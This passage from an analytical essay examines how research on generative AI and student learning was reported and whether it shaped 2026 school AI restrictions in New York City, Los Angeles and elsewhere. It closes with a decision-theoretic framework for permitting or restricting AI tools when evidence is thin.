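The entry's summary and its reasons for the classification are both marked as AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to report them as the OECD's views. In effect, a language model judged a news article about an unreviewed paper. The entry describes exam scores as "up to 20%" lower, although 20% was the average loss after about six months and the heaviest users lost 30%. It also describes the harm as greatest in the humanities, which fits politics and geography, but the loss in Chinese was the smallest of any subject. These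 errors are small, but the entry also treats the causal claim as settled and does not mention that the study is a working paper, which is more serious.

A month later, the OECD's own researchers were more careful and warned that the PISA results do not prove that AI lowers scores. Someone who cites "the OECD" on AI and learning could mean either the earlier statement or this warning.

### How caveats survive or disappear

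Scholars also omit caveats, though not always. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites the brain-recording study with both of its sample sizes, 54 and 18. *PAUSE* labels that study a preprint, but describes the ALEKS analysis of mathematics students as showing a "durable cost" on later supervised questions, although the practice records and the test results came from different students. Scholars repeat sample sizes more often than limits of the design, perhaps because a sample size takes a few characters and a design limit takes a sentence to explain.

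Nobody appears to have published a systematic analysis of the coverage of these three studies. The closest is *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025), which examined news coverage of ChatGPT's arrival in higher education and found significant hype and a tendency to challenge the credibility of experts. Because it concerns the launch, it doesn't show what share of later articles misreported a particular study. The examples here show how errors arose, but not how common they were.

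### Does a brain make a claim more convincing?

Of the three studies, only the brain-recording study included pictures of brains, which Juavinett estimates fill half of the paper. *Code Acts in Education*, a blog post republished by the education policy center NEPC, interprets the study's wide circulation as a sign of public fascination with locating learning in the brain.

Juavinett and Hicks refer their listeners to the best-known experiment on this, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, which Deena Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. They asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were sound, while others just restated the finding in different words. Some versions included a statement about brain scans that explained nothing. Adding this statement made the bad explanations noticeably more satisfying to ordinary adults and to students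 taking a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts.

Brain images seem to persuade people less than written neuroscience does. Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that undergraduates found the reasoning in invented news articles more convincing when the articles included a brain image. Robert Michael and colleagues tried to reproduce this in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, and concluded in 2013 that a brain image has little or no influence. In 2024, Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments on neuroscience and persuasion and found a mild average effect, stronger for text than for images.

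In *The public find articles about education more convincing*, Jarrett (2018) reports that irrelevant neuroscience also makes articles about education more persuasive, though he calls the wider research "messy, to say the least". So the phrase "brain connectivity" probably helped the ChatGPT study spread, more than the colored maps did. But a mild effect on ratings of persuasiveness can't explain worldwide coverage by itself.

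Readers' existing beliefs probably mattered more. In Watson and Nebel's *The Neuroscience Trap*, the education writer Andrew Watson admits that he stops being skeptical when a neuroscience study confirms something he already believes. He saw the same happen to colleagues who regularly warn teachers about weak research. His earlier example is a Norwegian brain study that people cited as evidence that handwritten notes improve memory, although the researchers had not measured memory. Nebel, a psychologist, read the methods of the ChatGPT study and drew the deliberately dull conclusion that people who copy and paste use their brains less than people who compose an essay.

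Several of the experts Mello interviewed welcomed the study because it supported their existing views. One called it the first neurological evidence of what many in the field had suspected. Another, Ryan Trattner, said it confirmed "what we already knew" and that ChatGPT "is not a learning tool". Trattner co-founded StudyFetch, which sells an AI learning platform, so he had a commercial reason to distinguish his product from ChatGPT. Mello also quoted an analyst, Mark Vena, who pointed out the small sample and said the study didn't prove long-term harm.

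### Reporting that got it right

Within two weeks, some journalists had covered the same paper well. Jones wrote about it for *Nature* on June 25, and *Scientific American* republished the article under the headline "Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?" Jones called the main result unsurprising and asked outside scientists what else could explain the more interesting results. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, raised two problems with the last session: the essay topics were familiar, and connectivity rose unexpectedly among people who switched to ChatGPT.

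Jones also got a more useful interview from Kosmyna, who told her that more brain connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, and that the paper could not establish whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think. Those two statements would have prevented most of the worst headlines, and a reporter with no training in neuroscience could have gotten them by asking.

Other outlets got parts of it right. Axios reported that the data on whether AI stunts or boosts thinking "simply isn't there yet", though its headline was "AI's great brain-rot experiment". *Time* corrected its article on June 23, six days after publication, by removing a paragraph that had misdescribed how the paper identified the version of ChatGPT, but it kept the headline about critical thinking.

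### Releasing before review

Kosmyna and Hauptmann defend the early release by saying that AI is spreading unusually fast. They expected peer review to take between four months and two years, and wanted feedback sooner. This is a good argument for posting a preprint. Public release let outsiders examine the paper, and a detailed comment by Stanković and colleagues appeared in January 2026. The Turkish classroom experiment was also public for about a year before a journal published it, and its main result still held after review. Waiting for review would not have guaranteed quality, as Wang and Fan's article shows.

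That is a weaker argument for publicizing the findings in the same week. Chow reported that people who had used ChatGPT and then wrote without it "remembered little of their own essays", but the paper contradicts itself on this point. A magazine reporter could hardly have found the contradiction in 206 pages within a week. An outside specialist with a few more weeks might have found it, and the authors could then have fixed it before millions of people formed an opinion about the study.

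Kosmyna's fear of "GPT kindergarten" was a weak reason to release her results early. If a policymaker had proposed one, an experiment on essay writing by university students would have been poor evidence against it. She made a better argument in the same interview when she told Chow that schools should test these tools before introducing them. That argument doesn't depend on her results, so she didn't need to release them early to make it.

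Waiting also has drawbacks. If Strömberg and colleagues had waited two years for a journal to publish their study, families and schools would have gone without the largest set of exam records on the subject while students kept using AI for homework. The case for early release is stronger when the possible harm is already under way and researchers have measured it directly, as with exam scores, than when the harm is feared in the future, among children the researchers did not study, as in the brain-recording study.

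## What governments and school systems decided, and what evidence they cited

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City barred it from classrooms through eighth grade, and Los Angeles blocked it on the devices it issues to students. Both decisions followed more than a year of alarming headlines about AI and the brain, but officials in neither city cited a study of learning as their reason. The White House didn't cite one either when it called for more AI in schools in 2025. Pressure from parents, worries about privacy, distrust of vendors and an existing campaign against screens explain the American restrictions better than any single study.

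### How to tell whether a study mattered

To test a claim that research shaped a policy, it helps to ask whether an official document cites the study, whether the study came out before the decision, and whether officials would have decided differently without it.

Citations don't reliably show whether a study influenced a decision. Press releases seldom have references, and officials may have read a study without mentioning it. Officials can also look for a supportive study after making up their minds. The sociologist Carol Weiss described this in 1979 as a political use of research, in which people use a study as ammunition for a position they already hold. She also described how ideas from research can gradually change how people think about a problem, without anyone remembering which study they came from.

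Nobody can know for certain what New York officials would have done without the brain-recording study. But officials sometimes explain what changed their minds, and a policy based on a particular finding should reflect what that finding implies.

### Banned and unbanned before the research

The Los Angeles school district first blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City's in January 2023, as Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* recounts. By May 2023, New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" the technology, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was considering more permissive rules. Both districts had blocked the chatbot and then moved toward allowing it before the first of the well-known experiments, Bastani and colleagues' study in Turkey, appeared in July 2024.

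Parents didn't immediately turn against AI after the experiment either. In September 2024, two months after its release, an elected parent council in Manhattan passed a resolution on AI in schools. CEC3's *Regarding Responsible Implementation of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools* (2024) acknowledged both opportunities and challenges in classroom AI. In December 2025, other New York parents were petitioning for a moratorium.

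### New York's draft guidance and the reaction to it

On March 24, 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft guidance that used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk. Staff could use AI to brainstorm, schedule and draft routine messages, but not to grade, counsel students or monitor behavior. A task force and an advisory council that included industry leaders had helped develop the guidance. The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, had earlier told a town hall that some educators saw potential in AI "to accelerate some learning", according to GovTech. The city's announcement cited no research for or against that view.

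The guidance included little on students' own use, which it marked yellow, and listed "cognitive offloading" and homework as topics still under development. Remapping Debate complained about these omissions two days later in *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026). By then the brain-recording preprint had been public for nine months and the Turkish experiment for twenty months. The draft shows no sign that these studies had much direct influence on the city's education officials.

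Opposition grew quickly. Groups friendly to the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, including one that had endorsed him, joined a rally on April 16, according to Politico's *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026). On April 27, Samuels halted plans for an AI-focused high school two days before a vote. Gregory Faulkner, who chairs the panel that would have voted, didn't believe any member would have supported the school (The Star, *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*, 2026). The objections went beyond AI, and Faulkner himself opposed the school's selective admissions.

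New York City received more than 6,000 comments on its draft by the May 8 deadline, 48% of them from educators and 42% from parents. On May 26, Chancellor Kamar Samuels said, "We missed the mark," according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). The next day Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers and a longtime supporter of AI for teachers, called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools.

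Twenty-nine of the 51 New York City Council members asked the city on June 9 to "immediately pause" generative AI in education (Bamberger, *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*). One of them, Carmen De La Rosa, had contributed a supportive comment to the city's March announcement, looking forward to "a workable future for technology in our schools". Later in June, officials postponed the final guidance, citing a "shifting national conversation" among other reasons (Chalkbeat). In July, Kamar Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready (Chalkbeat, *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*, 2026).

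### The moratorium of September 2

For one school year, the final policy bars student-facing generative AI from 2-K (the city's classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. That covers nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The policy also bans companion chatbots, which offer students emotional support, in every grade.

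Assistive technology, students learning English, and career programs such as computer science are exempt. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. High-school students must take two 45-minute lessons a year about how AI works and its risks, and up to 50,000 of them can join pilots of five AI products.

| Pilot product | What students do with it | Expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
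| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in mathematics | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos the teacher chose | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Use AI applications made for an assignment and check the output | Two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI solutions to local problems | One class period a week |

The same policy limits screen use in general. Children up to second grade get no individual screen time, and the city recommends daily caps of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

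Some campaigners had wanted more. Their petition had asked for two years, and Kelly Clancy, who founded a parents' group on AI in schools, complained that the screen caps were "easily ignored recommendations" and that the pilots would make high schoolers "guinea pigs for big tech". On the other side, Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called the move a "knee-jerk reaction" that would leave poorer children with less experience of AI. Both comments appear in Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

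### Which research people named

Research on learning appears in the campaign for the moratorium but almost disappears from the city's own documents.

| Document | Date | Research it names |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' petition | December 2025 | MIT brain-recording study, a RAND report |
| Community board resolution | February 2026 | Turkish school experiment, a survey-style correlation |
| City's announcement of draft guidance | March 2026 | None |
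| City Council members' letter | June 2026 | Links to an advocacy coalition's paper and a Brookings summary |
| Mayor's announcement | September 2026 | Two reports, neither about learning |
| City's written policy | September 2026 | Two publications, listed as reading for families |

Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, makes the weakest use of evidence. Haimson cites "a significant decrease in brain activity" among students who wrote essays with AI, and adds that AI use in education "rewires your brain". The MIT study did not test for rewiring. Haimson also says that RAND, a research organization, found no gains in teaching or learning from AI. Much of the petition is about other issues, such as student data, electricity prices, drinking water and the cost of contracts.

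Manhattan's Community Board 12, a neighborhood advisory body, cited a stronger study, the Turkish experiment, in its *Resolution on Use of AI in K-12 Public Schools* (2026). The board reported that students who practiced mathematics with ChatGPT programs did significantly worse on their assessments, but this was true of only one of the two chatbots tested. The board also used the paper's older title, which lacked the words "Without Guardrails". It acknowledged that no research existed on long-term effects.

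The council letter by Avilés and De La Rosa (2026) and their colleagues ends with links to the petition, a coalition's call for a pause, a one-page summary from the Brookings Institution, and a statement about a state audit. A council member who followed the links would have encountered research mostly through secondhand accounts.

The two reports mentioned in the mayor's announcement both appear in supporters' statements. Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon mentioned a report on AI models that lie and cheat, and the head of a technology industry group mentioned one on the number of tech jobs in the city. The written policy, New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, lists a pediatricians' policy statement and the Brookings report under "Additional Resources for Families", but doesn't present either as the basis for the moratorium.

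At the press conference, Mamdani said, "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle-school students. He excluded research paid for by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026)). His argument rests on a lack of evidence and puts the burden of proof on those who want AI in classrooms.

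His claim is nearly right. The closest exception is the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee middle schools, which found a small gain that may not have come from the AI. But evidence of harm in elementary school is just as scarce.

Advocates had been making the same argument for months. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a coalition's report that found no proven educational benefit from generative AI in schools and described the technology as marketed purely on "potential". That finding is defensible if "proven" means separating the AI's effect from that of the rest of the program. But it leaves out randomized trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where programs built around AI raised scores.

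### Did any of it change the decision?

Several studies came out early enough to have influenced the decision, including the Chinese working paper, which spread widely just before the announcement. But Samuels had promised stricter limits for young children in May, before that paper was public.

The chancellor attributes the change to families' distrust. At first, he said, the system's attitude was that "AI is here; we need to kind of figure it out." He assumed that families were afraid of the technology, then realized from their comments that they were angry and distrusted institutions, data security and education technology companies. The policy reflects feedback from the spring consultation, according to its text. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, writes more bluntly, "Parents forced this." Campaigners have an interest in claiming credit, but the chancellor's account largely agrees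 with theirs.

The policy also differs from what the best-known studies would suggest. The Chinese and ALEKS researchers worried mainly about students giving their homework to AI, which usually happens outside school. New York's moratorium covers classroom software, so a seventh grader can still use ChatGPT on a phone at home. When a reporter raised this, Samuels replied that the city would keep supporting teachers and talking with parents.

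The age limit also fits the evidence poorly. Nearly all the evidence of harm comes from teenagers and adults, and a policy based only on the ALEKS records would have started with high schools, where the change was largest. Mamdani instead justified the limit by comparing AI to a stove, which a 6-year-old is too young to use but a 16-year-old can learn to handle. An official could reasonably worry that young children are more vulnerable, but would be extending the studies' findings to ages that the researchers had barely examined.

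The slower kind of influence that Weiss described is more plausible. Samuels spoke of children "outsourcing" hard problems to a machine, and the written policy warns that AI makes it easier to "bypass thinking". Both ideas are close to the research on cognitive offloading. But the wording can't be traced to a particular paper, because teachers valued "productive struggle", another phrase from the press conference, long before ChatGPT.

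The brain-recording study may have had an indirect effect. It helped Haimson make her case in a petition that more than 3,000 people had signed by late May, and pressure of that kind swayed the city. It is impossible to know how many would have signed without the sentence about MIT. The campaign would probably have gone ahead anyway, because the petition included so many other grievances and the public was already angry about screens.

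News stories can make the link between research and the bans look firmer than it is. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) introduced the bans by noting that research had linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Readers could easily infer that this research prompted the bans, though no official in either city had said so.

### Los Angeles acts without a vote

In April 2026, the Los Angeles school board voted 6–0, with one recusal, to require screen-time limits for each grade, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* (2026). When the board enacted limits in June, it did not restrict students' use of AI and instead set up a committee to recommend a policy on it by the following year.

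At the committee's first meeting, on September 2, district staff announced that filtering software now blocked generative AI on student laptops and tablets. The announcement surprised the board members present. Dale estimates in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the block affects 378,000 students. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship.

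The chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, told Dale that "this is an emerging technology" and that the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the center of its decisions. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed classroom use and safeguards. Neither mentioned a study. Staff made the decision without a public vote, so no one had to set out the evidence in a debate.

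Parents had been pressing for a moratorium here as well. Members of the group Schools Beyond Screens came to the meeting to demand one and had to rewrite their speeches to say thank you instead. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) traces both cities' bans to parents' concern over education technology.

As in New York, students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices, unless they are signed in to a district account. The block also covers high schools, so it is stricter than New York's moratorium, although both cities had much the same research available. Officials following the evidence closely would have had to explain that difference.

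### Screens, phones and student data elsewhere

AI restrictions spread alongside rules about devices. Klein reports that more than a dozen American states considered limits on classroom technology in 2026, and seven passed laws. Republican-controlled Utah restricted screen time and banned schools from grading student work with AI. Its lawmakers have little in common politically with Mamdani, a democratic socialist, which suggests that the backlash isn't limited to one party.

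Politicians used phone policy as a model for AI policy. New York State had already banned phones during the school day. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former mathematics teacher, said at the mayor's press conference that lawmakers had more than a decade of evidence on smartphones and social media by the time of that ban. He was glad that the city was "not waiting a decade again" over AI, and so supported acting before comparable evidence existed.

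The school board in Portland, Oregon, paused generative AI in June 2026 through a budget amendment, over concerns about data and money. Virginia La Forte, the board member who led the effort, warned against companies that "profit from student data", according to Willamette Week's *School Board Pauses Generative Artificial Intelligence in PPS* (2026). Chicago had no ban by early September, but school board candidates there were signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium. Nationally, a coalition led by the nonprofit Fairplay was asking for a five-year moratorium (K-12 Dive).

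### Washington promotes AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14277 in April 2025 to bring AI into American schools. It called for teacher training, a national student competition and federal grants that could support AI-based tutoring. The stated reasons were economic leadership and preparing young people for work. The order cites no study of learning, and it was signed about two weeks before Wang and Fan's now-retracted meta-analysis was published, so that paper can't have prompted it.

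Later support relied on evidence that teachers were using AI. Rep. Kevin Kiley opened a House hearing in February 2026 by reporting that 60% of public-school teachers had used an AI tool for work in the previous school year (Kiley, 2026, *Opening Statement of Rep. Kevin Kiley*). He said AI could help them plan lessons and personalize teaching, but acknowledged major challenges. The survey shows that many teachers use AI, but not whether their students learn more.

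A federal rule that gives some AI projects priority for grants took effect on May 13, 2026, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. This report may be unreliable, because the same passage credits the federal education department with guidance that has the same dates as New York City's.

The administration was not consistent. In the same month, the Surgeon General's office recommended that schools limit screen time. On June 4, a Republican and a Democratic senator sent a letter asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate AI's effects on schools, and the GAO planned to do so, K-12 Dive reported. Evidence from that investigation would arrive more than a year after the order.

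### Estonia, South Korea and England

In February 2025, Estonia announced AI Leap, a partnership between the state and private companies. The program began that September with about 20,000 upper-secondary students and used a version of ChatGPT for education. Its name recalls Tiger Leap, the 1990s program that connected Estonian schools to the internet, and the country's leaders presented AI as the next such step. The Turkish experiment was already public when Estonia committed to AI Leap, but research on the program's own effects could begin only afterward.

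South Korea's education ministry announced AI digital textbooks in 2023, before any of the well-known trials, and brought them into classrooms in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computer science. The textbooks were mainly adaptive exercises rather than open chatbots, so most of the research on ChatGPT would have had limited relevance to them. After teachers, parents and opposition politicians objected, the ministry let schools decide whether to use the textbooks in the first year.

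In August 2025, South Korea's National Assembly removed AI digital textbooks' status as official textbooks and made them optional supplementary material. They had been in use for one term, too short for a full-year trial. A new government had taken office in June after its candidate campaigned against the textbooks' official status. Research might have influenced some votes, but the election and the dispute over costs, screens and teachers' workload are enough to explain the reversal.

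England has focused on the AI products themselves. The Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI tools in January 2025 and revised them a year later to cover pupils' cognitive development, including a preference for hints before full answers. This is much like how GPT Tutor worked, but good teachers have always worked this way too, and the similarity alone can't show that the Turkish experiment led to the rule. The rules are still under discussion, and Parliament's Education Committee has its own inquiry, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026).

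### What schools checked before they bought

School systems also make AI policy when they sign contracts, often with less publicity. New York's review of new software covers data privacy and security. In its written policy, the city commits to building the capacity to check other things, including "instructional effectiveness". The mayor has promised that reviews will consider prior research and a product's effect on teaching. Until they do, approval shows that a product met the city's privacy rules, but not whether students learn from it.

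Parents discovered some products only when their children used them. Council Member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints about children "talking into AI programs to learn how to read". New York City is switching off the AI features in 38 products, including Amira, one of these reading programs. If a company can't disable the AI, schools must drop the product. Officials had not published the full list when they announced the policy, and had admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

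In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot assistant that it promised would "revolutionize" education. AllHere, the company that built it, furloughed most of its staff within about three months, and the district took the chatbot offline. The district had launched Ed before the Turkish experiment was public, with more enthusiasm than the evidence supported. Later alarm about AI in education also went beyond the evidence.

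Some elected officials now want more control over contracts. Portland's school board must approve any contract involving generative AI, even one below its usual $150,000 threshold. *NYC Council Introduction 959* (2026), a bill introduced on June 30, would require New York City's schools to publish a yearly list of approved algorithmic tools and any limits on student use.

According to its written policy, New York City chose its five pilot products because they comply with privacy rules and are designed to leave the thinking to students. The policy cites no trial of any of the products. The city is still developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. Mamdani promised to judge the results when the school year ends, but the advisory coalition's recommendations are due in April 2027, about two months earlier.

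## How to decide while the evidence is thin

A school that waits for proof about AI still has to decide whether students can use chatbots in the meantime. It risks harming students if it allows chatbots and withholding useful help if it blocks them. Buying an AI tutor can be the hardest choice to reverse if the contract is long. Many students already use AI for school. In a 2025 survey cited in Barnard, Fesler and Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of American middle- and high-school students said they did.

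### A rule for permitting or restricting

Suppose that some use of AI either harms learning, costing the average student H, or helps it, adding B. Nobody knows which, but the probability of harm is p. Permitting it changes the average score by

(1 − p)B − pH,

while restricting it changes nothing. Restriction is therefore better when

p > B / (B + H).

If the possible loss H is 0.2 SD, roughly the loss from GPT Base in the Turkish classrooms, and the possible gain B is 0.1 SD, the median effect in Kraft's collection of education trials, the threshold probability of harm is B/(H + B) = 0.1/0.3, or one third. A school that puts the probability of harm at 40% should restrict the tool, even though it thinks the tool will probably help, because the possible loss is twice the possible gain.

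If the probability that the tool helps is one half, permitting it loses 0.05 SD on average, so the school should restrict it and get zero. If the school could learn the truth first, it would permit the tool only when it helps. It would then gain 0.1 SD half the time, or 0.05 SD per student on average. Economists call this the value of information. It is nearly as large as the gain from a year of the Khanmigo program in Tennessee. A real trial is worth less because its result can be wrong.

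The result depends heavily on H and B:

| Use of AI | H | B | Restrict if the probability of harm exceeds | Value of knowing the truth, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% | 0.05 SD |
| Homework with an open chatbot, using the Chinese loss | 0.7 | 0.1 | 13% | 0.05 SD |
| Supervised tutor with little risk | 0.05 | 0.25 | 83% | 0.025 SD |
| University course tutor | 0.37 | 0.3 | 45% | 0.15 SD |

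A school can thus block an open chatbot and allow a supervised tutor without contradicting itself. The last row combines a loss from a trial at the University of Maryland with a gain like the one in the 19-university trial. A test is most useful where both the harm and the benefit could be large.

The rule counts only test scores, not privacy, money or teachers' time. It also gives a loss the same weight as a gain of the same size. An official who thinks losses matter twice as much as gains should double H, which lowers the threshold in the starting example to 20%.

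### Decisions that can be undone

A district that can change its mind should be more willing to try something. Suppose it gives the tool to one year's students, learns whether it works, and then keeps or drops it for the next five years' students. Harm would affect one group of students, but a benefit would reach six. In the starting example, trying the tool is worthwhile unless the probability of harm exceeds

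6B / (6B + H) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%.

If the district has instead signed a six-year contract it can't leave, harm would also reach six groups, and the threshold falls back to one third. If it starts with only a tenth of its students, the threshold rises to 96%.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the trial gives the right answer and that the harm ends when the trial does. A student who misses a year of algebra may struggle in later courses, and gains for later students don't make up for that student's loss. A district also loses nothing by waiting for someone else to run a trial, but if every district waits, nobody runs one. A ban is easy to lift, but a district that bans a tool in all its schools at once learns nothing about the tool from the ban.

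### False certainty

No study supplies p. Officials have to judge it from trials of other tools in other places, and they often hear experts who sound much surer than they should. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) observes that stronger assumptions produce stronger conclusions but give people less reason to believe them. When two camps choose opposite assumptions, they produce what he calls "dueling certitudes".

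His example is American drug policy in the 1990s. Analysts at RAND estimated that reducing cocaine use by 1% through control in producing countries would cost an extra $783 million. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, studying operations against traffickers in those countries, put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. Politicians cited whichever study they liked. A committee that Manski chaired concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy. In the argument over AI, one side has similarly quoted a 20% fall in exam scores and the other, until the retraction, a gain of 0.867 SD.

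Manski also criticizes arguments that rest on the burden of proof. He writes that the economist Milton Friedman treated school vouchers as the better policy unless somebody proved otherwise, and a defender of public schools could do the same in reverse. Mayor Mamdani's remark that he had yet to see a study showing benefits for younger students has this form, as does the claim that schools must adopt AI unless critics prove harm. Placing the burden on one side can be reasonable if the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, but then an official should defend that judgment openly.

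Manski's remedy is to report conclusions under few assumptions first, then under more. He and Daniel Nagin did this for young offenders in Utah. The data suggested that confining everyone would increase reoffending if judges chose the sentences that minimized it, but would reduce it if judges confined only the higher-risk offenders.

Conclusions from the Chinese school records can also be sorted by the assumptions they need. With almost no assumptions, the records show that AI users' exam scores fell relative to those of non-users. If the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is the difference-in-differences assumption, then AI caused the whole relative fall. If many students also got a smartphone when they started using AI, AI may have caused only part of it. Predicting a similar loss in Ohio also requires assuming that homework contributes as much to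 exam results there as it does in China.

Advisers often object that officials want a single number. Manski tells a perhaps apocryphal story in which President Lyndon Johnson rejected a forecast given as a range: "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski doubts that officials are unable to handle uncertainty, since ordinary people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them.

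A range for p may not settle the choice. If p could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, it could be above or below the threshold of one third. One option is to minimize the largest possible loss from a wrong choice. If a share s of students gets the tool, the loss is sH if the tool is harmful and (1 − s)B if it is helpful. The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, at s = B/(B + H), which means giving the tool to a third of the students. Manski has recommended this kind of diversification in other work, partly because it creates a comparison group.

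### Whether a result will hold somewhere else

Even a perfect trial gives results only for the people in it. The philosopher Cartwright (2013) argues that a result from one place is evidence about another only if the program can play the same causal role in both places and the new place has the "support factors" the program needs to operate. Joyce and Cartwright apply this argument to schools in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*. They write that a randomized trial can support the claim "It worked", while a principal needs to know "It will work here".

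In the Nigerian after-school program, the likely causal role was to provide supervised English practice with feedback. The support factors included students who had volunteered, free afternoons and teachers who kept pairs on task. A school that buys the same chatbot for use at home has the software but almost none of these other conditions. In Tennessee, students seldom asked Khanmigo for help, so a crucial support factor was missing.

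Harm, like benefit, depends on support factors. GPT Base lowered scores where students could copy answers to graded practice and then had to solve similar problems alone. That loss is unlikely in a school where students practice on paper in class.

In one trial of AI advice for educators, Tutor CoPilot helped most when the human tutor had a low rating. In another, according to Walker and colleagues, a broader chatbot for teachers lowered achievement among students of lower-performing teachers. They suggest that the tools differed in the advice they gave and in the expertise needed to judge it. A buyer who knew only that "AI support helps weaker teachers" would have wrongly expected the chatbot to help them.

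Manski calls careless versions of this step "wishful extrapolation" and also warns that studies often measure a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Drug companies, for example, often test a heart drug by measuring cholesterol, because waiting for heart attacks takes too long. Similarly, a test given on the afternoon of a lesson is a stand-in for what students will know next year. In the American studies that Walker and colleagues newly added, the longest follow-ups they report for gains from AI took place within about a week.

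Joyce and Cartwright want researchers to collect much more information about how programs work in particular places. A principal who must decide on a purchase within days would struggle to do that herself, but she can at least ask what students in the trial did differently because of the tool, and whether anything in her own school would make students do the same.

### Findings that age and findings that last

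Bastani and colleagues ran the Turkish experiment in 2023 with GPT-4. A journal published it in 2025, and a Manhattan community board cited it in 2026 in a resolution about that year's AI products. None of these steps was unusually slow, but Barnard and colleagues warn that a tool may look different by the time researchers publish their results. EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, also warns that evidence for an established product rarely carries over to AI features added later. Accelerate, a nonprofit that commissions studies of classroom tools, relays this warning in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026).

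Some findings depend on how people learn and others on a particular product:

| Finding | Likely to last? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Students who skip practice learn less | Yes | A better chatbot makes practice easier to skip |
| Students misjudge how much they learn with help | Probably | People who reread a text made the same mistake long before ChatGPT |
| Few students wrote to Khanmigo | Partly | Khan Academy has redesigned it, but students also neglected older software |
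| GPT Base solved only 51% of the practice problems | No | Newer models are more accurate |
| Human tutors edited nearly a quarter of LearnLM's messages | No | The main fault was one model's pacing |

The same cause rarely keeps producing an effect of the same size. A school can accept that students learn less when they skip practice without expecting its own students to lose 17% or 20%.

Barnard and colleagues suggest judging each new tool by whether it gives students more of the experiences that decades of research have linked to learning, such as solving complex problems and discussing ideas in depth. This advice will still apply when new models come out, but it can only identify promising tools, not prove that they work. GPT Tutor looked promising in this sense, yet its users did no better on the exam than students without AI.

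### Ban first

The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and the policy researcher Nicol Turner Lee make the fullest argument for precaution. In *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It’s Time to Ban Generative AI* (2025), they want schools to stop students from using generative AI for essays, homework, studying and coding until researchers know how it affects learning and schools have adequate safeguards. They would exempt classes about AI itself. They say schools took years to recognize the risks of phones, and education is "too important for us to wait" for conclusive research this time. They also reject the idea that fairness means giving poorer children more AI, arguing that those children deserve equal protection from its misuse.

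Friedler reports that some of her third-year students had relied on AI in introductory programming courses and then could not begin harder assignments. This fits the evidence on skipped practice. But some students have always struggled in the third year, and she has no comparison group.

The weakest part of the proposal is "until we know," which sets no date or standard of evidence for ending the ban. If every school followed the advice, researchers would have to study adults, universities and other countries, and the results might not apply to American classrooms. A ban that exempted a few randomly chosen schools would avoid this problem, but Friedler and Turner Lee don't suggest one.

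*The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) makes a strong argument about how many students a tool reaches. Laurence Holt of the XQ Institute, an education organization, observed in 2024 that educational software often benefits only the 5% or so of students who use it as intended. Riley writes that chatbots don't have this problem, because students take them up without being told to. Suppose a tutor raises achievement by 0.25 SD for 5% of students, while an open chatbot lowers it by 0.2 SD for half of them. Averaged over all students, the tutor's gain is about 0.01 SD and the chatbot's loss is 0.10 SD. Gabriel Demombynes of the World Bank similarly warns that uncontrolled use could "swamp the gains" from carefully designed tools.

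However, Riley overstates the Chinese evidence. He presents a 24% loss on the high-school entrance exam among the earliest AI users as a fall in overall student performance. His argument is also mostly about AI that students find for themselves, so it's a better reason to change homework than to cancel a supervised AI tutor.

### Teach students to use it

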